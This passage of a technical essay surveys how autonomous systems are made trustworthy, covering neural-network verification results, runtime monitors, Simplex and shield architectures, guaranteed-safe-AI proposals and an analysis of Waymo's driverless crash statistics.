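For many machines nobody knows a suitable formula, so researchers train a second network as the certificate. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems of this kind, in which each network combined the certificate, the controller and a model of the machine. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. These proofs cover the machine's entire bounded state space, whereas most image problems cover only inputs close to a single picture. The problems are small, with 1,000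 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables.

Another set of problems tested Lyapunov functions, whose decrease over time shows that a system settles into a stable state. Two tools solved all 80, and the next best solved nine. The system was a simplified quadrotor whose motion the researchers approximated with a small network, so the proofs apply to the real aircraft only if that approximation is accurate enough.

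### Why size is only part of the difficulty

Two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Sasaki and colleagues include an example of a robot that must steer around an obstacle, with two controllers of identical shape. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained on whole regions of states instead of single points. The tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds for the second. Training on regions resembles Sifakis's preference for building properties into a system during design.

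For image classifiers, such training reduces accuracy. Kaulen's contribution to VNN-COMP 2026 describes networks that sort small photographs into ten kinds. One classifies 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and for 66 per cent of them its answer provably stays correct when every colour value may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For networks trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures fall to about 57 and 35 per cent. Even with 1,000 seconds per problem, the best tool could not decide 5 per cent of 60,000 problems.

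### No formula for a pedestrian

An engineer can define "close and on a collision course" with a few inequalities, but nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly those camera images that contain a pedestrian. Faster computers and better training would not supply this missing specification.

Researchers usually replace the missing definition with local robustness. They take a photograph that a person has labelled, allow each pixel to change within a small range, and prove that the network's answer stays the same. A photograph of another pedestrian, or of the same one a second later, almost certainly falls outside that range. For the camera-movement problems in the table, the proposers' example is a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre. Even many local proofs do not establish a failure rate on the road, because the next image the camera takes will probably fall outside the ranges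 they cover.

A network can also be much less accurate on images from elsewhere. One of the traffic-sign networks in the competition recognises 96 per cent of German test signs but 82 per cent of Chinese signs in the same categories.

Another approach joins the network to an image generator. In one set of problems, the generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, four other numbers vary the scene, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. A tool can prove that the estimate is close to the chosen distance for every setting in a given range, and the best tools settled 20 of 21 such problems. But the generator is also a trained network, so the proof covers only the scenes it draws, which may not include a lorry lying on its side.

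*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). The distance proof is a verification result. Checking whether the generator's pictures represent real roads is validation, which engineers can do only by comparing the pictures with real images. Sifakis's claim that perception needs empirical evidence therefore still holds, even when part of the argument is a proof.

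### When the weights change

A proof about a network applies only to the weights it had at the time. If training continues, the engineer needs a new proof.

For small networks, the simplest solution is to run the verifier again. All 186 ACAS Xu problems, at no more than 116 seconds each, take at most six hours, which a manufacturer that updates its software once a month could easily repeat. For larger networks, it helps to reuse parts of the earlier proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that records which case splits led to the old proof and tries them first on the modified network. On average, this made verification 3.8 times faster for ACAS Xu and 2.4 times faster for image classifiers. The old splits only guide the search, so the new proof is as strong as one made from scratch. They are less likely to help after a large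 change.

An engineer can also prove a property for a range of weights in advance, as Zubair, Johnson and colleagues have done. In the small network above, suppose each of the four weights inside the brackets may change by up to 5 per cent. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the first unit gives at most 1.05 and the second at most 1.05 − 0.95 = 0.1, so *y* is at most 1.15. By symmetry, the same bound holds when *x*₂ is larger. Any retrained version within those limits therefore satisfies *y* ≤ 1.5, and the engineer doesn't need a new proof.

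These proofs are of little use for a network that keeps learning while it operates, unless something keeps the weights within the proven range or a separate mechanism blocks unsafe commands.

### The case for wider guarantees

Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry think formal methods can cover far more than isolated networks, and they set out a programme for this in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They accept that environments, specifications and learned components are all hard to formalise. For the pedestrian problem, they propose specifying what the whole system must do, such as keeping a safe distance from obstacles, and deriving from that what perception must deliver.

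This makes the requirement much easier to work with. A car that needs 40 m to stop can briefly miss a pedestrian 90 m away without danger. Engineers might therefore require perception to report every obstacle within 60 m, with a distance error of no more than 3 m, and they don't have to define what a pedestrian looks like. To check the requirement, though, they still need a model of the environment that links obstacles to images, such as a simulator that records where it has placed each person, and that model is now the hard part.

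*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, among them Seshia and Clark Barrett, one of Reluplex's inventors, generalises the approach. It calls for three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

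The guarantee may be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm.

The most persuasive part of the case is that the verifier only has to check the plan or small controller that an AI system proposes, not the system's network. A proposal that fails the check is never used. The network can therefore be any size, and it can be retrained, because the verifier checks every new proposal. AI systems could also help people write the world models and find the proofs.

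Power grids suit this approach better than roads because much of the world model comes from physics. In the grid problems of VNN-COMP 2026, a neural network proposes generator settings, and verification tools check how far these could violate limits on power flow and voltage when demand varies. The best tool settled 68 of the 69 problems. Each proof still covers only demand close to one chosen pattern, and someone had to decide how large a violation was tolerable.

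Critics focus on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail for a proof to give a strong guarantee against complex threats, such as those involving human biology. Sifakis had already raised a similar objection about faithful models. Advocates can reply that a cautious model does not need every detail, just as the braking proof needs only a lower limit on how hard a car can brake. This reply works when engineers know which quantities matter. It is weaker for an AI system that searches millions of plans, since the selected plan may pass the check only because the model omits the harm that plan would do.

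The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. It aimed to combine world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within proven limits. Energy networks were among the possible uses. The tools in the 2026 competitions can check grid settings around a known pattern of demand, but the largest closed-loop controllers they handle have only about a thousand neurons. A gatekeeper for a large AI system would therefore have to check the system's proposals rather than the system itself, and people would still have to establish that the gatekeeper's world model includes whatever could go wrong.

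## Checking and correcting a system while it runs

A gatekeeper checks an AI system's proposals while the system is operating. Sifakis came to runtime checks through the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft, whose designers have long added mechanisms that respond to faults as they occur. In 2018 he proposed making these mechanisms adaptive. The aim, which he calls autonomic correctness, is for the system to keep returning itself to a trustworthy state instead of relying only on guarantees its designers established beforehand.

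### Detection, isolation and recovery

When designers prove that a system works under nominal conditions, with reliable sensors and correctly interpreted signals, they also establish which of its states are trustworthy. For a car, these could be the states in which it can stop within its free space. A harmful event, such as a sensor failure, may take the system out of its trustworthy states, but a resilient system ends up in a state that is not yet fatal. Sifakis describes the return to a trustworthy state as detection, isolation and recovery.

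Suppose a car's radar wrongly reports an empty road. The software detects the fault because the camera shows a lorry. It isolates the radar by keeping its data from the planner. To recover, the car slows down until it can stop within the camera's range.

Sifakis thinks recovery is much harder to design for autonomous systems because the right response to a hazard depends on the surroundings. Sifakis and Harel cite an analysis that lists 176 hazards for automated vehicles. If each could occur in only 20 kinds of traffic situation, engineers would need 3,520 responses, and another 308,000 for pairs of hazards that occur together.

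Sifakis wants one adaptive mechanism to manage computing time, energy and other resources for the whole system, instead of reserving resources for the worst case of each hazard. Critical goals would get resources first, and goals such as comfort would get whatever is left. This would avoid idle reserves, but working out a response takes time, and a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m in half a second. Sifakis accepts that complex decision methods may delay recovery, and he wrote in 2018 that the conditions for a rigorous design method were far from met.

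### A hybrid of models and learning

Sifakis and David Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, argue in their 2023 paper that neither models nor machine learning alone can produce a trustworthy autonomous system.

Besides its difficulties with requirements and faithful models, purely model-based engineering has no good substitute for neural networks in perception. It also suits projects that start from scratch, but companies often build complex systems by modifying old ones.

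In the purely learned alternative, a single network turns camera images into steering and braking. Sifakis and Harel object that no rigorous method exists for validating such a network. They mention an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, an error that people avoid because they know traffic lights are not in the sky. More training would probably remove this error, but engineers could not tell by inspecting the network which similar errors remained.

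Sifakis and Harel's hybrid design uses neural networks for perception and model-based programs for decisions, which are made on three levels. The lowest level keeps the car on its path and away from obstacles, the middle carries out manoeuvres such as overtaking, and the highest plans the journey. They consider the middle level the hardest, because a manoeuvre must stay safe while the surroundings change unpredictably. Engineers can verify each level separately, but must also show that the levels work together. For example, an overtaking program may try to accelerate when the distance-keeping program has to brake. Sifakis and Harel call the result "relative verification" because, like the collision proofs, it assumes that the learned parts are correct.

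The design also involves a trade-off between trustworthiness and performance, because giving a learned controller more freedom lets designers benefit more from its skill but guarantee less. Sifakis and Harel think autonomous systems will probably not reach aviation's level of confidence, and they suggest dividing the work between people and machines instead of seeking total autonomy. Shankar Sastry, who is more optimistic about proof in his programme for verified AI, also favours a hybrid. According to IO+'s *Beyond the chatbot* (2026), he told a Dutch conference that engineers should combine provable control theory with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

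### The autonomics programme

The hybrid proposal is part of a wider research programme. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) call for a shared engineering foundation for autonomous systems and describe three gaps it should fill.

- *Specification.* It is hard to state even a simple goal, such as cleaning a room. The instructions could list movements, kinds of dirt or the desired condition of the floor, and none of these tells the robot whether it may unplug a lamp that is in the way.
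- *Analysis.* Suppose a delivery vehicle drives between two posts that are barely far enough apart. The test looks like a success, but the vehicle may have misclassified the posts. Engineers therefore need a record of what it perceived as well as what it did.
- *Combining models and learning.* A learned component could read traffic signs while an ordinary program enforces the speed limit. A program could also keep the car in its lane on a clean road, with a learned component taking over on sand. Something must then decide whether the road is sandy, and designers have to choose how to build that part too.

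Harel and colleagues argue that many of these problems would remain even if researchers solved every open problem about neural networks. For example, someone would still have to specify what a delivery vehicle should do when an expensive, urgent delivery involves a safety risk. *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (2021), which Harel and Marron also wrote with Sifakis, adds the difficulty of summarising what a system did in a form that a court could use. Both papers set out an agenda and report no experiments. Engineers already have several mechanisms for deciding when a learned component may act.

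### Compiling a monitor from a property

In Sifakis and Harel's runtime architecture, a trusted monitor switches from an untrusted system to a trusted one when it detects a problem. If engineers can write the required property in temporal logic, a program can generate the monitor.

One example is the rule that after a fault, a car must not move off until a technician has reset it. Its formula is G (fault ⇒ (¬move W reset)), where W means "until, if ever". A compiler can turn the formula into a three-state automaton that reads one event at a time.

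| Current state | After a fault | After a reset | After the car moves off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Blocked | Clear | Clear |
| Blocked | Blocked | Clear | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor has to store only its current state, however long the car runs. If a rule applies to every vehicle, the program first writes a copy of the rule for each vehicle present and then compiles the copies. Because the monitor follows only the current run, it avoids state explosion but provides no guarantee about other runs.

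Some properties are unsuitable for monitoring. A monitor can never show that "the car eventually moves again" is false, because the car might still move later. Engineers have to add a deadline, such as ten minutes, which turns the statement into a safety property.

A monitor for "no collision" would report a violation only when the cars touched. Sifakis and Harel stress that detection must come early enough for the trusted system to act, which requires knowing how the vehicle moves.

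### When to switch

The best-known arrangement for switching in time is Simplex, which Lui Sha pioneered. It has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simple trusted controller, and a rule for switching between them. Sifakis and Harel describe Simplex as shutting the system down in a safe state, but later versions can also switch back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, the untrusted controller takes over again once the system is safe and stable.

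Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry. The trusted controller brakes at 5 m/s², and 0.5 seconds pass between the decision to switch and the start of braking. The total distance the car needs is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m.

The monitor must therefore switch while at least 50 m remain. If it switches at 45 m, the car has only 35 m left to brake and hits the lorry at √(400 − 350), or about 7 m/s.

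This calculation assumes the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the learned controller can accelerate at 2 m/s² for that half second, the car reaches 21 m/s and needs 54.4 m in total. A monitor that checks ten times a second adds about 2 m, because the car travels that far between checks.

The calculation stays the same when the learned controller changes, which is useful for systems that learn while they run. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) describes several frameworks in which a trusted module runs alongside a learning one and tolerates its faults. Engineers still have to verify the monitor and model the brakes, the delay and the distance measurement.

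### A pendulum with a backup controller

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tried the arrangement on a real machine. A motor turns a horizontal arm, and a pole at the arm's end must stay upright. A small neural network balances the pole, with a conventional controller as backup.

The researchers combined the angles and speeds of the arm and pole into an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance. They estimate that the backup can always recover when the index is below 1. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1. It returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

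When a strong push disturbed the pole, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor then switched to the backup, which restored the balance. The monitor could also switch if the network's output came late. The network ran on a separate part of the computer, so a crash or attack there would not disable the monitor. The slowest of 10,000 measured control cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

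The experiment supports the design but is not a proof. A single bad command could in principle carry the pole beyond recovery before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the next state before allowing the command. Nesti and colleagues omitted this step because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They never needed it in their extensive tests. They checked the estimate by sampling the region's boundary in simulation, which they acknowledge cannot give an absolute guarantee.

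A pendulum also has simple, known equations. For a wheeled rover in a corridor, the same researchers used safety zones based on lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

### Shields as games

Simplex hands over control completely, whereas a shield rejects or replaces individual unsafe actions and otherwise leaves the learned controller in control. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes both from a safety filter, which changes a command as little as possible, for instance by lowering a requested speed to the highest safe value.

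Engineers can compute a shield by treating the system's operation as a game in which the agent takes the controllable actions and the environment takes the uncontrollable ones. Sifakis divides actions the same way when he describes planning. He also helped develop the theory of these games. In 1995 he wrote a paper with Oded Maler and Amir Pnueli on controllers for timed systems, which he cited in 2018.

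Imagine a robot moving towards a wall, with its distance from the wall measured in cells. Its speed is between 0 and 3 cells per turn. Each turn, it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves at the new speed. The floor is slippery, so whenever the robot moves, it may slide one cell further. The robot controls its speed but not whether it slides. It crashes if its distance from the wall reaches 0.

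An algorithm can compute the robot's shield by working backwards from the crash:

1. At speed 2 with a gap of 1 or 2, the robot may crash even if it slows to speed 1, because it could travel 2 cells. At speed 3, the same applies to gaps of 1 to 3. The algorithm marks all these states as lost.
2. At speed 3 with a gap of 4 or 5, the robot can avoid a crash this turn. But slowing to speed 2 may leave it with a gap of 1 or 2, which is already a lost state, so the algorithm marks these states too.
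3. Another pass finds no new lost states, and the algorithm stops.

| Speed | Smallest safe gap | Speeds the shield permits next, with a gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 |

A learned controller may choose any of the permitted speeds. The shield blocks an action only if an unlucky series of slides could then make a crash unavoidable, so it is no stricter than necessary.

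Planning for the worst case may still be too cautious if the robot rarely slides. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that uses a model to compute the risk of each action and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Its developers trained agents in a grid world with lava and a slippery floor, using thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents soon earned high rewards with few violations of the safety rule. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but violated the rule throughout training.

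All these calculations depend on the model. If the robot can slide two cells instead of one, the table is wrong. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) identifies this dependence on explicit physical models as the main bottleneck of formal shields. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) adjusts the shield during operation to account for changes in system properties that cannot be observed directly. The method reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and it required little extra computation.

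### What safety costs

A shield can prevent accidents by preventing the system from doing anything useful, so its safety record means little without a measure of the system's performance. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) compares shields by both safety and the share of actions they still permit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) shows how much performance a shield can take away. The table gives its results for a difficult version of a simulated task with a pole on a moving cart.

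| Method | Average reward | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own shield | 30.7 | 1.000 |
| MPS, another shield | 43.2 | 1.000 |
| DMPS, another shield | 65.1 | 1.000 |
| CPO, training with a limit on violations | 152.0 | 0.980 |
| PPO-Lag, training with a penalty for violations | 171.0 | 0.811 |

The paper's theorem guarantees a safety probability of at least 0.98. CPO reached this level in the test and earned about five times the shield's reward, but the theorem does not cover it. On an easier version of the task, all three shields earned the full reward of 200 with perfect safety, so the reward lost to shielding depends heavily on the task. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller kept the robot upright without any contribution from the learned policy.

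Robot arms show a similar pattern. *CarryOn* (2026) tests a geometric shield on neural networks that turn images and instructions into arm movements. With one network, OpenVLA-OFT, the share of attempts with a safety violation fell from 42.0 per cent under an existing safety layer, VLSA, to 17.2 per cent under the shield. But the share that completed the task without a violation rose only from 12.3 to 14.8 per cent, while the share that failed safely rose from 45.7 to 68.0 per cent. The shield therefore mostly turned unsafe attempts into safe failures. Computing time was not the obstacle, since each geometric check took 21 milliseconds, compared with 171 for perception.

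For cars, a major drawback of runtime checking is unnecessary braking. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design that pairs a learned driving system with a conventional lidar detector. The detector is certain to find any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and this detection limit determines a maximum safe speed. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the detector makes the car stop. But the car also stops for obstacles beside its lane, because the detector has no information about where the lane is.

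The new design lets the detector use the learned system's lane markings. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. Bansal, Sha and their co-authors prove that this preserves the original guarantee if the learned system fails only at detecting obstacles. They report that the design reduced excessive caution in simulations with parked obstacles.

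However, the new design protects less well than the earlier one when lane detection also fails. Suppose a lane error alone leads to unsafe driving with probability 0.1 and an undetected obstacle with probability 0.5, and a lane error misleads the lidar detector with probability 0.4. If both errors occur, the paper's formulas give a risk of 0.55 without a safety layer, 0.10 with the earlier design and 0.28 with the new one. The guarantee excludes this case, but low sun or heavy rain could plausibly cause both errors at once.

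Bansal and colleagues also describe a way for the safety layer to intervene less without relying on lane markings. The layer sends the detected obstacle to the planner, which then proposes a new route. The car stops only if the new route is also unsafe.

### Rules for language-model agents

Developers can place similar checks between a language model and the tools it uses. A program could block any payment above a fixed limit, whatever justification the model generates. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) recommends enforcing rules during operation in this way rather than relying on training or on detecting violations afterwards. It also notes that a language model's "supervisor" is often another model that critiques the first model's output, not a certified controller. A rule against manipulating the user has no formula comparable to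 a payment limit, which is easy to check.

### Where runtime checks fail

A monitor cannot react to a hazard that its sensors miss. Bansal and colleagues assume that no sensor fails and that obstacles do not move towards the car. A second sensor helps most if it fails under different conditions from the first. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if the second sensor misses a tenth of the obstacles that the first one misses, perhaps because heavy rain affects both, the rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

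The trusted controller also needs a safe action to take. Stopping is usually safe for a robot in a corridor, but not for a car on a railway crossing, and an aeroplane in flight cannot stop at all. An alarm is therefore not enough without a working backup, as *Towards Safe World Models* points out.

A human driver is a poor backup in an emergency. If a driver needs 8 seconds to understand the situation, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 160 m in that time. Sifakis and Harel call this kind of supervision "a very risky idea". The risk limits their proposal to share work between people and machines. People can more easily take over tasks that leave time to think, such as choosing a route round a closed road.

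Engineers write the monitored properties in advance, so a monitor can miss hazards they did not foresee. Harel and colleagues ask whether a valet-parking robot would detect a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath it. A monitor that checks only the distance to other vehicles would miss both. Harel and colleagues propose tools that detect unexpected behaviour automatically, but admit that this seems impossible without an adequate specification of what counts as unexpected.

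Engineers can reduce the problem by defining properties in terms of effects instead of causes. "Always be able to stop before the nearest solid object" covers a fallen mattress, an escaped cow and a broken-down lorry, even if nobody anticipated them. If the sensors detect the object and stopping is the right response, this rule spares engineers much of the work of listing hazards, which Sifakis considers hopeless. It does not help the child in the parked car, who is in danger because the car is standing still.

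## Evidence from road mileage and deployed fleets

Road records include hazards that are missing from engineers' models, such as a mattress lying in the road, as well as failures of the cameras, brakes and code. Researchers can also count collisions with pedestrians without a mathematical model of pedestrians. In 2016 there was too little of this evidence to settle much, but one company, Waymo, has since driven far enough without human drivers to allow a serious comparison.

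### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports 271.3 million driverless miles on its safety data page, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts crashes involving its cars, whoever was at fault, and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

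| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| *Injury crashes by type:* | | | | |
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
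| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The totals in the first three rows follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals come from a simple Poisson calculation, which is standard for counts of rare events. It treats the human figures as exact, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The latest, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

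Front-to-rear crashes fell least, probably because a car can do little to stop others from running into it. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all US operators of automated vehicles. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front only about 12 times (95 per cent interval 5 to 23) for every 100 times that another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers, the two counts are equal.

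The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate is thus 68 per cent lower, with an interval of roughly 60 to 76 per cent by the same Poisson calculation. If the researchers had missed as many reportable crashes as they found, Waymo's rate would still be 37 per cent lower.

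The IIHS found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. But its results for all reportable crashes varied by city, with 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The size of the benefit depends on which crashes researchers count and which human drivers they choose for comparison. Both analyses rely on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage data.

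### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo adjusts the injury-crash rate for human drivers upward because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

Empty cars complicate injury comparisons because they have fewer people to injure. Jang found that 52 per cent of driverless crashes involved an empty automated car. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the more severe driverless crashes, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes with human drivers. Counting only occupied automated cars raises the 28 per cent to 44, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence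 that the cars have fewer violent crashes.

Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that the comparison includes old cars and distracted drivers, so it mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. But by Waymo's figures, this braking prevents about half of the crashes in which the equipped car hits the one ahead, and these are a quarter of all crashes. It would therefore prevent about one crash in eight, far too few to explain the result at junctions. Waymo also cites an insurance study of 25 million miles that found 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for the newest human-driven cars.

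Almost all the evidence is about one company, Waymo. Other US operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Waymo's comparison also excludes motorways and includes little or no driving in snow.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate *r* per mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a failure is e^(−*rn*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *r*, testers need enough miles to make this probability no more than 0.05. That requires *rn* ≥ ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

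*n* ≈ 3/*r*.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2013, so a fleet would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before releasing a car.

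Waymo has now driven almost exactly that distance, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. Researchers have to decide whether to count crashes that the automated car did not cause. Counting one such death against the fleet raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and counting two raises it to 578 million. The national death rate is also a poor comparison, because it includes motorways and every kind of vehicle. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

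Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate it to within 20 per cent, researchers must observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in 2026, driving that far would take 42 years.

The same formula gives the 300 million failure-free hours needed to demonstrate Sifakis's standard of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Waymo's mileage amounts to about 11 million hours at 25 miles per hour. If a failure means any involvement in a crash with serious injury or death, the rates compare as follows:

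| | Rate per hour at 25 miles per hour |
|---|---|
| Human drivers | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Waymo | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sifakis's standard | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

Waymo's rate is about 19 times lower than the human rate and 28 times higher than the standard. Other drivers probably caused some of those crashes, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo. Still, it explains how Sifakis can call such a car far from trustworthy and a public-health researcher can call it a large improvement without either being wrong about the numbers.

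### What an update does to the count

These calculations hold only if the failure rate stays the same, and an update may change it. Strictly speaking, the mile count restarts with each new version. If Waymo changed its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths, that would show only that the death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human figure. If a system keeps learning as it drives, no two miles test exactly the same version.

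Waymo pools data from all versions of its driving system and argues that safety researchers have long done the same, for instance when they combine data on emergency brakes from several manufacturers. Pooled data can show how much harm the service has prevented so far, but they cannot rule out that last week's version is worse than the average.

Pooling matters much less for common events. Over 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their present rate, about 12. One month would be enough to show a difference that large. So a manufacturer could notice fairly quickly if an update caused many more minor injuries, but not if it caused a rare kind of fatal crash.

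Engineers also know something about a new version before it drives anywhere. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes work on how much driving can add to the confidence they already have. Suppose a new version has a death rate of either 0.1 or 2 per 100 million miles, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. Engineers who were 90 per cent sure of the lower rate beforehand should now be 98 per cent sure, and those who were 50 per cent sure should now be 87 per cent sure.

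The earlier confidence has to be based on evidence, such as proofs, tests or experience with the previous version. For example, a proof that the driving policy is unchanged would be a good reason to carry over some of the old mileage. Field data is therefore more useful alongside the methods of the earlier sections than in place of them.

### Sifakis's objections to mileage

In an interview in October 2026, while attending the launch of a Chinese robotaxi research project, Sifakis objected to companies that advertise large numbers of simulated miles (吴, 2026, *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强*). Such a number means little to someone who does not know the situations, the weather and the configuration of the system. A billion simulated miles on a dry, empty road might include fewer difficult situations than an afternoon of city driving.

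Simulation is more informative when its relation to real driving is known. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations cover only crashes that people had, and an autopilot may have others. Sifakis likewise said in the interview that automated cars may handle situations that people find hard and fail in ones that people find easy.

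He also wants a coverage criterion, a statement of which dangerous situations the tests must include, and says that the industry lacks a good theory for producing one. This objection is weaker against real miles than against simulated ones. Researchers can estimate the crash rate in Phoenix without a list of dangerous situations, because cars driving there meet them about as often as they occur. They do need a list when a company moves to a city with snow or opens a service on motorways. Sifakis therefore distinguishes driving safely in a limited area from driving safely anywhere.

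His last objection is that a car may handle situations safely on their own but not in combination. It may overtake safely and merge safely, but be unsafe when it has to merge straight after overtaking, perhaps because it arrives too fast. This does not contradict the theorem about successive situations that Li and colleagues rely on, because the theorem requires the car to drive safely in every situation as it actually enters it. A test that always starts the merge at a comfortable speed does not establish that. Road miles again have an advantage, because they consist of whole journeys and include common combinations many times, but rare combinations remain a problem.

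### The case for counting harm

Defenders of field data can accept most of these points and still argue that Sifakis is asking for the wrong thing, because the public cares about how many people get hurt. Waymo (2026) claims that its cars have spared at least 841 people an injury, based on a comparison that found 841 fewer injury crashes. Counting injuries doesn't require understanding the neural networks. Society has also never demanded 10⁻⁸ failures per hour from human drivers. A RAND modelling study that Waymo cites found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

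I think this is too quick a way to settle release decisions, but a strong reason not to keep a fleet with Waymo's record off the road until somebody proves it safe, because the delay would injure people.

The safety benefit depends on what the robotaxi replaces. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If each passenger mile requires one empty mile, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles becomes 1.34 per million passenger miles. For a passenger who would otherwise have driven, at the human rate of 3.77, the reduction is then 64 per cent instead of 82. The reduction is larger than 64 per cent for a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi, because taxis also drive empty miles.

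### When many cars fail together

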